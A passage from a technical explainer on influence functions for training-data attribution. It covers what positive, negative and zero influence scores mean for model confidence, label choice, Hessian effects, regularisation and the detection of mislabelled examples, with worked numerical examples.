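Passing the check establishes the sign convention but doesn't show that the other scores are accurate. In the two-parameter model described earlier, keeping only the Hessian's diagonal leaves the training example's self-influence at 1.25, the same as with the full Hessian, but reverses the sign of that example's score for the test input.

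## What does a positive or negative score say about the model's confidence?

Han and colleagues take a positive score to mean that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score to mean that removing it would raise that confidence. This interpretation holds only if the test loss uses the model's predicted label. They used that label even when it was wrong, because they wanted to explain the decision the model made.

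### From loss to confidence

At the predicted label, the test loss is −log p, so the confidence p equals exp(−test loss). If removing a training example changes the test loss by ΔL, the confidence becomes

p · exp(−ΔL)

For small changes, the new confidence is about p − p · ΔL. The influence function estimates ΔL as S/n, so the estimated change in confidence is −p · S/n. Since p and n are positive, confidence is estimated to fall when S is positive and rise when S is negative.

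In the ten-label model, the estimated changes in test loss convert to a confidence of 0.78 after removing a 1 and 0.884 after removing a 0 (0.88 with the linear version). Retraining gives 0.778 and 0.889. The exponential conversion is exact, so its errors all come from the estimates of ΔL. These errors can produce an impossible confidence. For example, the test loss is 0.051 at a confidence of 0.95, so if the scores of several examples add up to a predicted fall of 0.1, the conversion gives a confidence of 1.05.

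For one test input, p is the same for every training example, so ranking the examples by S also ranks them by their estimated effect on confidence. Scores for different test inputs can't be compared this way because p can differ. For example, a rise of 0.02 in test loss lowers a confidence of 0.9 by about 0.018, but a confidence of 0.5 by only about 0.01.

*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) avoids the conversion by replacing the test loss with the predicted probability. For a single input, this leaves the ranking of training examples unchanged, but the scores are in units of probability, so they can be added up and compared with a threshold. *TRAK* (2023), a related method for tracing predictions to training data, uses the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equals θ in the ten-label model. Loss falls whenever probability or log-odds rise,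 so an example that supports a label under one of these measures supports it under all three.

### The predicted label and the true label

When the model is right, the predicted label is the true label, so there is only one score to compute. When it is wrong, the meaning of the score depends on which label is used. A positive score at the predicted label means that the training example makes the model more confident in its mistake, while a positive score at the true label means that the example makes the correct answer more probable.

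Suppose the ten-label model predicts 1 for an input whose true label is 0. The test gradient at the true label is 0.8 instead of −0.2, so each 1 in the training set scores (0.8 × −0.2)/0.16 = −1, and each 0 scores (0.8 × 0.8)/0.16 = 4.

| Prediction of 1 | Label in the test loss | Score of a 1 | Score of a 0 | Removing an example with a positive score should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 (predicted and true) | 0.25 | −1 | lower confidence in the correct answer |
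| Wrong | 1 (predicted) | 0.25 | −1 | lower confidence in the mistake |
| Wrong | 0 (true) | −1 | 4 | make the correct answer less probable |

The same kind of training example can therefore count as helpful or harmful, depending on the label used to compute the test loss. Han and colleagues suggest that training examples with high positive scores may explain why their model misclassified a film review. Jørgensen and colleagues used the true label to study a handwritten 4 that their network classified as a 2. Among the ten most influential training images, they describe six 2s that look like the test image as harmful and three 4s as helpful. If they had used the predicted label, the 2s would probably have counted as supporting examples.

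*AIDE* (2024), a method that explains predictions by showing training examples, pairs each test input with its actual class but describes examples with positive influence as supporting the prediction. This description is accurate when the prediction is correct, but when the model misclassifies an input, those examples support the actual class instead.

### Why the flip is exact only with two labels

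With two labels, lowering the probability p of one raises the probability 1 − p of the other by the same amount. The gradient of −log p is −∇p/p, and the gradient of −log(1 − p) is ∇p/(1 − p), which is −p/(1 − p) times as large. Switching the test example's label therefore multiplies every score by the same negative number. When p = 0.8, that number is −4, so a score of 0.25 becomes −1 and a score of −1 becomes 4.

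Both sets of scores imply the same change in confidence. At the true label, removing a 0 should raise the test loss by 4/10 = 0.4. The linear conversion then lowers the probability of 0 from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12, which leaves 0.88 for label 1, as before.

With three labels, the probability that one label loses can go to either of the others. Suppose six of the ten training examples are labeled A, three are labeled B and one is labeled C, and a classifier gives each label a probability equal to its share. It predicts A with a confidence of 0.6. If the true label is B, the training examples have the following scores.

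| Training label | Score at the predicted label, A | Score at the true label, B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 2.33 |
| C | −1 | −1 |

The scores of the A and B examples change sign when influence is measured on the correct answer, B, instead of the model's prediction, A. The C example lowers the probability of both, so removing it raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.667 and that of B from 0.3 to 0.333.

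Most classifiers with several labels use a softmax, a function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) shows how the softmax produces the pattern. A training example puts a positive weight of 1 minus the label's probability on its own label, and a negative weight equal to minus the label's probability on every other label. The training example labeled C has weights of 0.9 on C, −0.6 on A and −0.3 on B, so it counts against both A and B.

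TRAK uses the log-odds of one label against all the others combined, which reduces the problem to two sides again. When the log-odds of A rise, the log-odds of "not A" fall by the same amount, but we can't tell from this whether B or C became less probable.

The score of an existing example also doesn't predict the effect of changing its label. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* proves that a prediction based on this score alone is the same whichever label the example receives. In the three-label model, relabelling an A as B raises the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.4, while relabelling it as C leaves B at 0.3, even though the A's score at label B is −1 in both cases. Koh and Liang avoid the problem by treating the change as removing the old example and adding the new one. This predicts that the test loss at B will fall by 0.33 if the A becomes a B and stay the same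 if it becomes a C. The loss actually falls by 0.29 in the first case and stays the same in the second.

### Would the predicted label change?

A classifier with two labels usually changes its answer when its confidence falls below 0.5, and the sign of a score doesn't show how close the confidence is to that threshold. The ten-label model's prediction changes only after seven of the eight 1s are removed. Adding up the linear estimates would not predict this change, because each 1 has an estimated effect of −0.02, so removing all eight would seem to leave a confidence of 0.64.

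Yang and colleagues used such sums to look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a prediction. Their simpler method starts with the most strongly supporting example and adds others until the estimated probability crosses the threshold. A better version then updates the parameters as if those examples were gone, recalculates the examples' effects and looks for a smaller set. For a film-review classifier based on word counts, the better version reduced the average set size from 247 examples to 151. It found a set for 78% of the test reviews, but for only 12% of the student essays given to a similar classifier.

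Reversing a more confident prediction tended to require removing more training examples, but for some confident predictions, removing only a few was enough. In one case, the model classified a positive film review as negative, and the estimated effect of removing a single training review was enough to reverse the decision. Many other training reviews presumably also had positive scores for that prediction, so the sign alone would not have identified the decisive one.

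With two labels, removing an opposing example should only make the model more confident in the same answer, but with three it can change the answer. Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, and removing a training example changes them to 0.41, 0.43 and 0.16. The example has a negative score at the predicted label because removing it raises confidence in A, but the prediction still changes from A to B.

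### Was the confidence justified?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 0.8 confidence are correct. A supporting example raises the model's confidence even if it was already too high.

Suppose that only 60% of the inputs the ten-label model will be used on are labelled 1. Its confidence of 0.8 is then too high. Each 1 in the training set supports the prediction, but removing one would bring the confidence closer to 0.6. The scores show this only when they are averaged over many test inputs, using the true labels. A training example labelled 1 scores 0.25 on the 60% of inputs labelled 1 and −1 on the 40% labelled 0, for an average of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.25. Removing it should therefore lower the average test loss by 0.25/10 = 0.025.

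A training example can also support a prediction while being a poor reason for it. Yang and colleagues argue that the single training review in their example only superficially resembles the misclassified one. They suggest that people affected by an automated decision could challenge it by disputing the training examples it depends on. Such a dispute requires someone to read the examples and judge their content and labels.

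### Regression

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price, and its usual loss is the squared error. The gradient of half the squared error is the residual (the predicted value minus the true one) times the gradient of the predicted value. An example's influence on this halved loss is therefore the residual times its influence on the predicted value, so the two influences have opposite signs whenever the prediction is too low.

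Suppose removing one sale from the training data would lower a predicted house price from 300,000 to 299,000. If the house actually sold for 280,000, removing the sale improves the prediction, so the sale opposes the prediction in terms of loss. If the house sold for 320,000, removing the sale makes the prediction worse, so the same sale supports it. The same is true of the ten-label model, because its test gradient, p minus the label, is also a residual.

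The residual can't be calculated without the true value. Grens and colleagues have no true spectra for their planets, so they can't establish which training examples harm a prediction. Instead, they flag examples that strongly influence the prediction and that the model fits badly.

They also use influence to estimate how reliable a prediction is, because their model doesn't output a confidence estimate. They square each training example's influence on the predicted value, add up the squares and scale the result by the size of the prediction. Squaring discards the signs, so effects in opposite directions can't cancel. On simulated spectra, where the true values were known, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.81 with errors in the shape of the spectrum and 0.69 with errors in its scale.

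### Language models

A language model gives a probability to each token of a reply in turn. Grosse and colleagues use the reply's log-probability in place of the test loss. It is the sum of the logarithms of those token probabilities, so it describes one exact reply to one prompt.

The probability of a reply's exact wording can differ greatly from the model's confidence in the answer. A reply of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total log-probability of about −35, or roughly one chance in a thousand trillion, but many other wordings could express the same answer. A training sequence can make the reply more probable by favouring its tone or a common phrase, without affecting the reply's claim. The sum over tokens can also hide opposite effects, such as a large rise for one word and a smaller fall for another.

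Longer passages usually have lower total log-probabilities because they add up more negative numbers. *LUMOS* (2026) therefore averages the log-probabilities over an answer's tokens to measure how strongly a model favours the answer, separately from whether it is correct. Averaging can overcorrect for length. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), which tested whether models choose the right verb form, singular verbs of two tokens had higher averages than plural verbs of one token at every point after early training. For influence on a single fixed reply, totals and averages give the same signs and ranking, because averaging divides every score by the same number of tokens.

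*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes adapting TRAK to language models by averaging the log-odds of each token. This can give an influence score a different sign than log-probability would, because log-odds are very sensitive to changes near a probability of 1. Suppose that adding a training sequence raises one token's probability from 0.99 to 0.991 and lowers another's from 0.5 to 0.495. The log-probability of the two tokens together falls by 0.009, but their average log-odds rise by 0.043, so whether the sequence opposes or supports the text depends on the measure.

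A training example can raise a reply's probability without raising it relative to the alternatives, since their probabilities may rise too. Sindlinger and colleagues compared pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A training sentence about boys getting hurt might make both more likely, so they subtracted each training sentence's score for the incorrect version from its score for the correct one. For reflexive pronouns, and for words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, the subtraction was essential for finding training sentences with the relevant grammar. For facts and two other kinds of grammar, the scores for the correct version alone gave a similar ranking.

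Language models can also express confidence in words, and this need not match their token probabilities. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) had models answer a question and then write the probability that the answer was correct. If a model writes "0.3", a training document that supports this text makes an expression of doubt more likely, so a positive score can accompany low stated confidence.

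For each answer, Xia and colleagues retrieved training documents that resembled the question and answer, and others that resembled the request for a probability and the model's response. They compared the two groups by gradient similarity, without a Hessian. For OLMo2-13B, a model with public training data, the documents about the question scored higher in only 0.78 comparisons for every one in which the documents about confidence did. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42. They conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

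Their scores cover the whole exchange, including the question and the answer. When they left out the model's stated probability, the ratio for OLMo2-13B changed only from 0.78 to 0.75. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also means that the scores barely depend on the stated probability, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a particular document raised or lowered it.

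## What makes a training example support or oppose a prediction?

In logistic regression, the sign of an influence score depends on whether the training example and the test input have the same label and whether their inputs are similar or opposed. Similarity depends on the rest of the training data as well as the two inputs, so an example can oppose a prediction that matches its own label. Koh and Liang's formula separates these two factors from a third, how badly the model fits each example, which affects the size of the score but not its sign.

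### The formula for logistic regression

Logistic regression gives each feature of an input a weight, adds up the weighted features and turns the total into a probability. A feature might be the brightness of one pixel or the number of times a word occurs. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, x for a training example's list of features, y for its label, and q for the probability that the model gives to that label. The gradient of the example's loss is −y(1 − q)x. Putting the training and test gradients into the formula for S gives

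S = (y_test · y) × (1 − q_test)(1 − q) × (x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x)

The first bracket is +1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. The example's misfit, 1 − q, is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. The last bracket measures the similarity of the two inputs and can be negative.

In the ten-label model every input is the same, so x is always 1 and the similarity is always 1/0.16 = 6.25. The labels alone therefore decide the sign. When inputs vary, there are four possibilities:

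| | Positive similarity | Negative similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | supports | opposes |
| Different label | opposes | supports |

The misfit can greatly change the size of a score. If the model gives one training example's label a probability of 0.99 and another's a probability of 0.1, the second example has 90 times the influence of the first, other things being equal. Koh and Liang checked this factor on a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the training misfit, the formula greatly overestimated the influence of many images whose true influence was close to zero.

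An example can have a large misfit without being mislabeled. Koh and Liang also trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish in photographs, and the training image whose label received the lowest probability showed both animals. That probability was 0.77 and the next lowest was 0.90, so the image had more than twice the misfit of any other.

With three or more labels, a training example can support a prediction of a different label even when the inputs are similar. Suppose a model gives a test input probabilities of 0.45 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.40 for C, so it predicts A. It gives a similar training example, labelled B, probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Subtracting 1 from the probability of A for the test input, and from the probability of B for the training example, gives errors of (−0.55, 0.15, 0.40) and (0.1, −0.7, 0.6). The products of matching entries add up to +0.08. Because this sum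 is positive and the inputs are similar, the B example supports the prediction of A if the Hessian is left out. Its main effect is to make C less probable.

### How the Hessian reverses the sign

The two-parameter model described earlier had a Hessian with 0.8 off the diagonal, and its score had the opposite sign to the plain product of the gradients. Strengthening the link between the parameters makes the reversal larger. Let the Hessian be

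[1, 0.9]
[0.9, 1]

and keep the same gradients, (1, 0) for the test input and (0.5, 1) for the training example, whose plain product is +0.5. The inverse Hessian is

(1/0.19) × [1, −0.9]
(1/0.19) × [−0.9, 1]

and multiplying it by the training gradient gives (−2.1, 2.9). The test gradient picks out the first entry, so the score is about −2.1.

If c is the off-diagonal entry, the score is (0.5 − c)/(1 − c²). It is +0.5 when the parameters are independent (c = 0), zero at c = 0.5 and negative for larger c. The value of c can change while the example's labels, misfit and features stay the same, because c depends on the whole training set.

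In an image classifier, c is large when two pixels are usually bright together. Suppose a training image of a 7 is bright mainly at the second pixel, and a test image of a 7 is bright only at the first. Extra weight on the training image makes the second pixel stronger evidence for a 7. The first pixel then has to become weaker evidence for a 7 so that the predictions for all the other images stay roughly the same. Only the first pixel is bright in the test image, so the model becomes less confident that it is a 7.

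Koh and Liang found this effect in their classifier of 1s and 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training 7 would support a test image of a 7 and every training 1 would oppose it. With the Hessian, many of the opposing examples were 7s. One that they show looks quite unlike the test image, and including it in the training set made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7.

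Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli (2023) prove in *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization* that label agreement determines the sign for a two-label classifier of this kind if no feature is negative and any negative entries in H⁻¹ are small enough to ignore. The sign would then carry no information beyond the labels.

The second condition is hard to meet. If no feature is negative, the Hessian has no negative entries, and its inverse must then have some unless the Hessian is diagonal, which requires that no two features ever occur in the same example. The classifier that Kounavis and colleagues study also has a constant term, which occurs in every example, so its H⁻¹ must have some negative entries. They leave testing whether those entries are negligible in practice to later work. Such entries were evidently not negligible in Koh and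 Liang's digit classifier.

Methods that leave out the Hessian can't detect these reversals. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (2024) still argues for using the plain product of gradients, because approximations of the inverse can be unstable and their errors are hard to measure. It adds that heavy damping amounts to leaving the Hessian out, since it makes the inverse resemble the identity matrix. In the example above, damping of 0.8 brings the score to zero, and damping of 1 makes it slightly positive. Sindlinger and colleagues include a version without the Hessian among their three methods because it needs no preparation beyond computing one gradient per example.

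*Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* found that the product of gradients was almost always positive for pairs of correctly labelled film reviews with the same label. For pairs with different labels, it clustered around zero and was as likely to be positive as negative. This suggests that examples with the same label usually support each other, but examples with different labels don't reliably oppose each other. Leaving out the Hessian probably affects this result too. Without it, the measurement, which used only the last layer's gradients, couldn't have detected same-label examples that oppose each other in the way Koh and Liang's 7s do.

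### What the signs revealed in four models

**Dog photographs that supported a fish prediction.** Koh and Liang built a classifier of dogs and fish from Inception v3, an image network already trained on other photographs. They trained only its top layer, so the classifier is a logistic regression on the features that the rest of the network computes. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that here compared images pixel by pixel. Both learned from 900 photographs of each animal and correctly classified the same test image of a fish.

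In the pixel-based classifier, fish that resembled the test image mostly supported the prediction and dogs mostly opposed it. Images far from the test image had almost no influence. In the Inception classifier, some fish and some dogs supported the prediction, while others opposed it. Some of the strongest supporting examples were dogs that the network represented very differently from the test fish. These dogs had positive scores because their labels differed from the prediction and their similarity to the test image was negative. A training image can therefore support a prediction in one model and oppose the same prediction in another.

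In Koh and Liang's readmission experiment, the model learned from about 20,000 patients with 127 features each, one of which recorded whether the patient was a child. Only four children remained in the training data, so the other records did little to constrain that feature's weight. For a misclassified child, the signs of the four children's influence scores depended on their labels, with three opposing the correct answer and one supporting it. Inspecting the model's weights would not have exposed the problem, because 14 other features had larger weights.

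The three opposing records were accurate. The error arose because 20 other children, none of whom had returned to hospital, were missing from the training data. Deleting the three records might correct the error on this test child, but it would leave only one child to represent all the rest. Restoring the 20 missing records would be better.

Han and colleagues' sentence-pair model correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The strongest supporting examples were pairs whose two sentences shared most of their words, though they had little to do with secretaries or passive verbs. One paired two identical sentences, and another paired "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with a reordered version of the same advice.

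The strongest opposing examples also paired sentences that shared most of their words, but their label was "does not follow". Han and colleagues suspected that the model relied on shared words instead of grammar. The opposing examples are as much evidence for this as the supporting ones, because they have the same word overlap with the other label.

Han and colleagues then measured the pattern by fitting a curve for each test pair, with word overlap plotted against influence score. A positive curvature means that overlap is highest among the examples with the most extreme scores, whether positive or negative. On test pairs designed to have complete overlap, the average curvature was almost the same whether the model answered "follows" (0.00328) or "does not follow" (0.00330). On 50 ordinary pairs, it was about a fifth as large. When they added a "not" to the second sentence, the curvature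 for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the curvature for negation went from negative to positive. They caution that finding a feature among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

Jørgensen and colleagues trained a network on the original digits, without changing any labels, and it misread a 4 as a 2. Six of the most influential training images for this 4 were 2s, and they opposed the correct answer because the test image looked like a 2.

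They repeated the exercise with the network they had trained with some 9s relabelled as 4s. For one misclassified digit, the ten strongest opposing examples were all relabelled images, and the ten strongest supporting examples were all correctly labelled 9s. Both ordinary and mislabelled digits can therefore have strongly opposing scores, and telling them apart requires looking at the images.

### Opposing examples are often good examples

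A training example that opposes some predictions can still be worth keeping. In the ten-label model, the two 0s oppose every prediction of 1, but if 80% of future inputs are labelled 1, the training set has the right proportion of 0s. Averaged over future inputs at their true labels, the score of a 0 is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the formula predicts no gain from removing one. Retraining without one 0 raises the average test loss from 0.500 to 0.534. If both were removed, the model would become ever more certain of 1 as training continued, and its loss on inputs labelled 0 would grow without limit.

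Labels in real data are sometimes debatable, and the sign of an influence score doesn't show whether a label is correct. In one of Han and colleagues' two opposing examples, John says that something might be so, and the second sentence nearly paraphrases his remark. Many readers would say that the second sentence does follow from the first, whatever the label. In the other example, the second sentence substitutes personal finance for a campaign about personal finance, so the label "does not follow" is plainly right.

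A positive score is equally weak evidence that an example is a good one, even when the prediction is correct. The strongest supporting examples are often ones the model gets wrong, because their misfit is large. Barshan and colleagues found the strongest supporting training image for each of 10,000 test digits. Only 2,704 different images appeared among them, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.17.

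The same pattern appeared in a network that guesses the language of a surname. The examples that most strongly supported its correct classification of "Vasyukov" as Russian were Russian names that it had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". After each score was divided by a measure of the example's overall effect on the model, the top examples were names like "Gasyukov" and "Tsarakov". The first group has a large effect on training because the model gets those names wrong, but the second group would make more sense to a person who wants to know why the model chose Russian.

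### How to look for wrong labels

Since the sign for one prediction can't identify a mislabelled example, researchers use other quantities. One is self-influence. For logistic regression it is

S(train, train) = (1 − q)² × (xᵀ H⁻¹ x)

Self-influence can't be negative, so only its size can help identify a wrong label. A mislabeled example usually contradicts the examples around it, so the model's error on it is large, and so is its self-influence. Zhu and Cangelosi describe a model as adjusting to fit such an example, whereas the rest of the data already supports a typical clean one. They recommend ranking examples by self-influence to decide which labels a person should check first.

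Koh and Liang tested this on a spam filter. They took 4,147 training emails, flipped the labels of a random 10% and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They simulated a person checking emails in order of self-influence and correcting any flipped label. Checking in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and much faster than checking at random. None of the methods used the test emails. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips.

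The formula may explain why self-influence did better than training loss. A mislabeled email full of rare words can pull the model towards its wrong label, which lowers the email's loss and makes it look less suspicious. The factor xᵀH⁻¹x is large for such an email, which partly offsets the lower loss.

The choice of estimator also affects how well self-influence scores identify mislabelled examples. *f-INE* (2025) ranked handwritten digits by self-influence after mislabelling 20% of them. Its own method found the errors about as well as TracIn, and did 3.83% better than influence functions on average and 13.85% better than TRAK.

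High self-influence marks examples that are unusual for the model, and some of these are correct. In the ten-label model, a 0 has 16 times the self-influence of a 1 even if both 0s are correct. Averaging scores over a separate validation set can show whether one of the 0s is wrong, provided the validation labels are correct. Suppose one of the 0s should have been a 1, so 90% of validation inputs are labelled 1. The average score of a 0 is then 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5, compared with zero when the proportions were right. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) uses the same reasoning, that a wrong label should raise the validation loss and so have negative influence. But both 0s score −0.5 because their inputs are identical, and nothing in the data shows which of them is wrong.

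A weakness of summing scores over a validation set is that positive and negative scores can cancel. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compared four ways of combining TracIn scores on three image datasets and three tabular ones. Self-influence was best at finding labels flipped at random, and the plain sum over validation examples was worst. Self-influence did worse when few labels were wrong, and much worse when all the errors were in one class.

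*Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* proposes a different remedy for cancellation. A mislabelled example tends to strongly oppose correct examples of its true class, while its effects on other classes are small and erratic. The true class is unknown, so the method averages the example's scores separately over clean examples of each class and keeps the lowest average. In tests on text with deliberately corrupted labels, the method was more accurate than averaging over all classes together, for every influence measure except cosine similarity, which discards the size of the gradients. Those tests didn't include self-influence, and the class-based method did no better than self-influence when Myrtakis and colleagues compared them.

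None of the four methods found images that didn't belong in the dataset, such as pictures of clothing inserted among handwritten digits and given one of the digit labels. The network had learned to classify the inserted images perfectly. A likely reason is that an example the model fits well has a small misfit, however out of place it is.

Jørgensen and colleagues found medical images harder than digits. They flipped 20% of the positive labels in a set of chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lungs. The flipped examples again tended to oppose the correct answers, but so did many correctly labelled ones. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten strongest opposing examples had flipped labels, and some of the ten had odd patterns or artefacts. They suggest that the network may not have fully learned the structure of the X-rays, and that computing the Hessian for only its last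 layer may have made the scores less reliable.

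## Does a score of zero mean that the example has no effect?

A score of zero is a prediction that removing the example would not change the loss on one test input. The example may still affect other predictions, or affect this one in combination with other examples. At an exact minimum of the average training loss, the scores for any test input sum to zero. But a penalty on large parameters or stopping training early can shift all the scores up or down together, which may change the sign of a score near zero.

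### Why the scores sum to zero

The scores sum to zero, as in the ten-label model, because each is computed by multiplying a training gradient by the same vector, s = H⁻¹∇L(test), and the training gradients sum to zero at the minimum. They must also sum to zero because giving every example the same extra weight only multiplies the training loss by a constant. This doesn't move the minimum, so the effects of the extra weights cancel.

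The scores sum to zero whatever matrix replaces H⁻¹, so a sum of zero is no evidence that the approximation of the Hessian is good. The sum must cover the whole training set, because the scores of a sample from it can have a nonzero average.

Supporting examples can't occur without opposing ones, so opposing examples aren't evidence of bad data. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) considers data that follow a straight line plus random noise. Although nothing is wrong with the data or the model, about half of the data points should have negative scores, because the noise is equally likely to push the slope up or down. These scores measure influence on the slope instead of a test loss, but they sum to zero for the same reason.

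### What moves the zero point

Developers often add an L2 penalty to the training loss to discourage large parameters. The penalty is (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ sets its strength and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. At the new minimum, ∇R(θ) + λθ = 0, so the average training gradient is −λθ instead of zero. If the gradients in the influence formula leave out the penalty, the average score becomes

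mean S = −λ∇L(test)ᵀH⁻¹θ

where H includes the curvature of the penalty.

Suppose a penalty with λ of about 0.046 lowers the ten-label model's confidence from 0.8 to 0.75. The Hessian is then 0.233, and the training gradients are −0.25 for a 1 and 0.75 for a 0. For a test input labelled 1, each 1 scores 0.268 and each 0 scores −0.805, so the mean score is 0.054 rather than zero. Koh and Liang avoid this offset by including the penalty in each example's loss. This adds λθ = 0.05 to every training gradient, which changes the scores to 0.215 and −0.858, and the ten scores again sum to zero. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* keeps the penalty separate from each example's loss.

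These two versions describe different experiments. If the penalty is separate, removing an example leaves the penalty at full strength, so it counts for more relative to the remaining data. If the penalty is part of each example's loss, removing an example also removes its share of the penalty. Retraining the penalised model without one of the 1s raises the test loss by 0.030 in the first case and 0.024 in the second, and the formula predicts 0.027 and 0.021. The offset from a separate penalty is therefore a real effect, since it also appears when the model is retrained.

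*A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) also puts the penalty in each example's loss, and includes it in the test loss too. The scores still sum to zero, but each one gains the term λθᵀH⁻¹∇L(train), which differs between training examples and so can change their ranking. Because the test loss is no longer just −log p, the sign of a score no longer directly shows whether confidence rises or falls.

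Early stopping has a similar effect on the average. If training stops before the minimum, the average training gradient is some vector g, and the mean score is ∇L(test)ᵀH⁻¹g. In an appendix, Koh and Liang consider what happens if training then continues with a single Newton step, a jump to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss. With extra weight ε on one example, the step is approximately

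−H⁻¹g − ε · H⁻¹∇L(train)

The first term is the same for every example, because it is the step that training would have taken anyway. The influence formula estimates only the second term.

Suppose the ten-label model trains without a penalty and stops at a confidence of 0.75. Each 1 then scores 0.333, so removing a 1 should raise the test loss by 0.033. But another training step on all ten labels would lower the test loss by an estimated 0.067, so removing a 1 and taking the step would lower it by 0.033. Someone who compared this new loss with the loss before the step would wrongly conclude that the 1 had opposed the prediction.

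Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, solve this problem by continuing training twice from the same model, once with the example and once without it. Taking the difference between the two results cancels what they call the "effect due to further training alone". They also derive a fuller influence formula, which replaces ∇L(train) with

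∇L(train) + ∇²L(train) · Δθ

where ∇²L(train) is the Hessian of the example's own loss and Δθ is the movement that further training on all the data would cause. The usual formula drops the second term, which is zero at an exact minimum. If there is no damping, keeping it makes the scores sum to zero even when training is unfinished, because the extra terms add up to exactly cancel the leftover gradient.

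In the ten-label model, every example has the same curvature, so the correction is the same as subtracting the mean score of 0.067. It also improves the estimates:

| Change in test loss, relative to continued training on all ten labels | Removing a 1 | Removing a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | +0.033 | −0.100 |
| With the correction | +0.027 | −0.107 |
| Both runs trained to the minimum | +0.028 | −0.105 |

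When examples differ in curvature, subtracting the mean only approximates this correction.

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking, and it reverses the sign only of scores smaller in size than the shift. A large part of the training set can have scores that small. If 9,000 of 10,000 scores lie between −0.05 and 0.05, a shift of 0.05 could reverse thousands of signs without changing those of the strongest supporting and opposing examples.

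### What a standardised score measures

Han and colleagues standardise the scores using z-normalisation. The ten-label model's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so 0.25 becomes 0.5 and −1 becomes −2. The model that stopped at a confidence of 0.75 has different raw scores but the same standardised scores, 0.5 and −2. A positive standardised score means that the example's influence is above average, which matches the removal interpretation only if the mean is close to zero.

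Whether subtracting the mean helps depends on where the offset came from. After early stopping, it approximates Wei and colleagues' correction. With a separate penalty, it changes what the score estimates, from the effect of removing the example to the effect of spreading its weight evenly over the whole training set. Classical statistics usually estimates the second effect, since its influence function adds weight to one data point and scales down all the others to keep the total at one. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2021) uses this fixed total to justify subtracting the mean from any influence function. After the subtraction, a score of zero means that the example's influence is average.

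Dividing by the standard deviation hides how large the effects are. Multiplying every raw score by 1,000 leaves the standardised scores unchanged, so a test input that no training example affects much can still have standardised scores of 3 and −3.

### When an example with a zero score matters

Raw scores can all be close to zero because the test loss is flat. In logistic regression, the test gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so a prediction with a confidence of 0.999 has scores 200 times smaller than one with a confidence of 0.8, other things being equal. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which proposes another way to find the training examples behind a prediction, reports a case where influence functions gave every training example a score of zero.

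A training example with a score of zero may still affect the prediction. Suppose a model predicts the average of its training values, which are 1, 2 and 6, and the test value is 3. The prediction is also 3, so the test gradient is zero and all three scores are zero. But removing the 6 would change the prediction to 1.5, and removing the 1 would change it to 4. Removing any of the three values would raise the test loss. The scores don't show this because they are straight-line estimates based on the slope of the loss, which is zero at its minimum.

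Ye and colleagues saw this shrinkage in an image classifier whose training set had many wrong labels. As they tuned the model on validation data, the standard scores of the correctly labelled examples moved towards zero, and the scores separated those examples from the mislabelled ones less well.

A training example that has a score of zero for one test input can also have a nonzero score for another. In the two-parameter model described earlier, the score was zero when the off-diagonal Hessian entry was 0.5. Extra weight on that training example doesn't move the first parameter, but it lowers the second at a rate of 1. The score was zero because the test loss, with gradient (1, 0), depended only on the first parameter. For a test input whose gradient is (0, 1), the same training example has a score of 1.

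Two examples with zero scores can have a large effect together, even on a single prediction. Suppose a linear model of house prices has a parameter for swimming pools, and only two houses in the training set have one. Both sold for exactly 10,000 more than similar houses without a pool, so the model fits them perfectly and their gradients are zero. Removing one house changes nothing, because the other still sets the value of a pool at 10,000. Removing both leaves the model with no information about pools. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* raises the same possibility for larger clusters of similar examples. The formula estimates a group's effect by adding up its members' scores, so it predicts no effect for the two houses.

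### Three meanings of "least influential"

The phrase "least influential" can refer to the examples with scores nearest zero, the most negative scores or the lowest positions in a ranking. If four training examples have scores of 0.9, 0.02, −0.01 and −1.2, the phrase could refer to the example with the score nearest zero, −0.01, or the one with the most negative score, −1.2.

| Meaning | Example it selects |
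|---|---|
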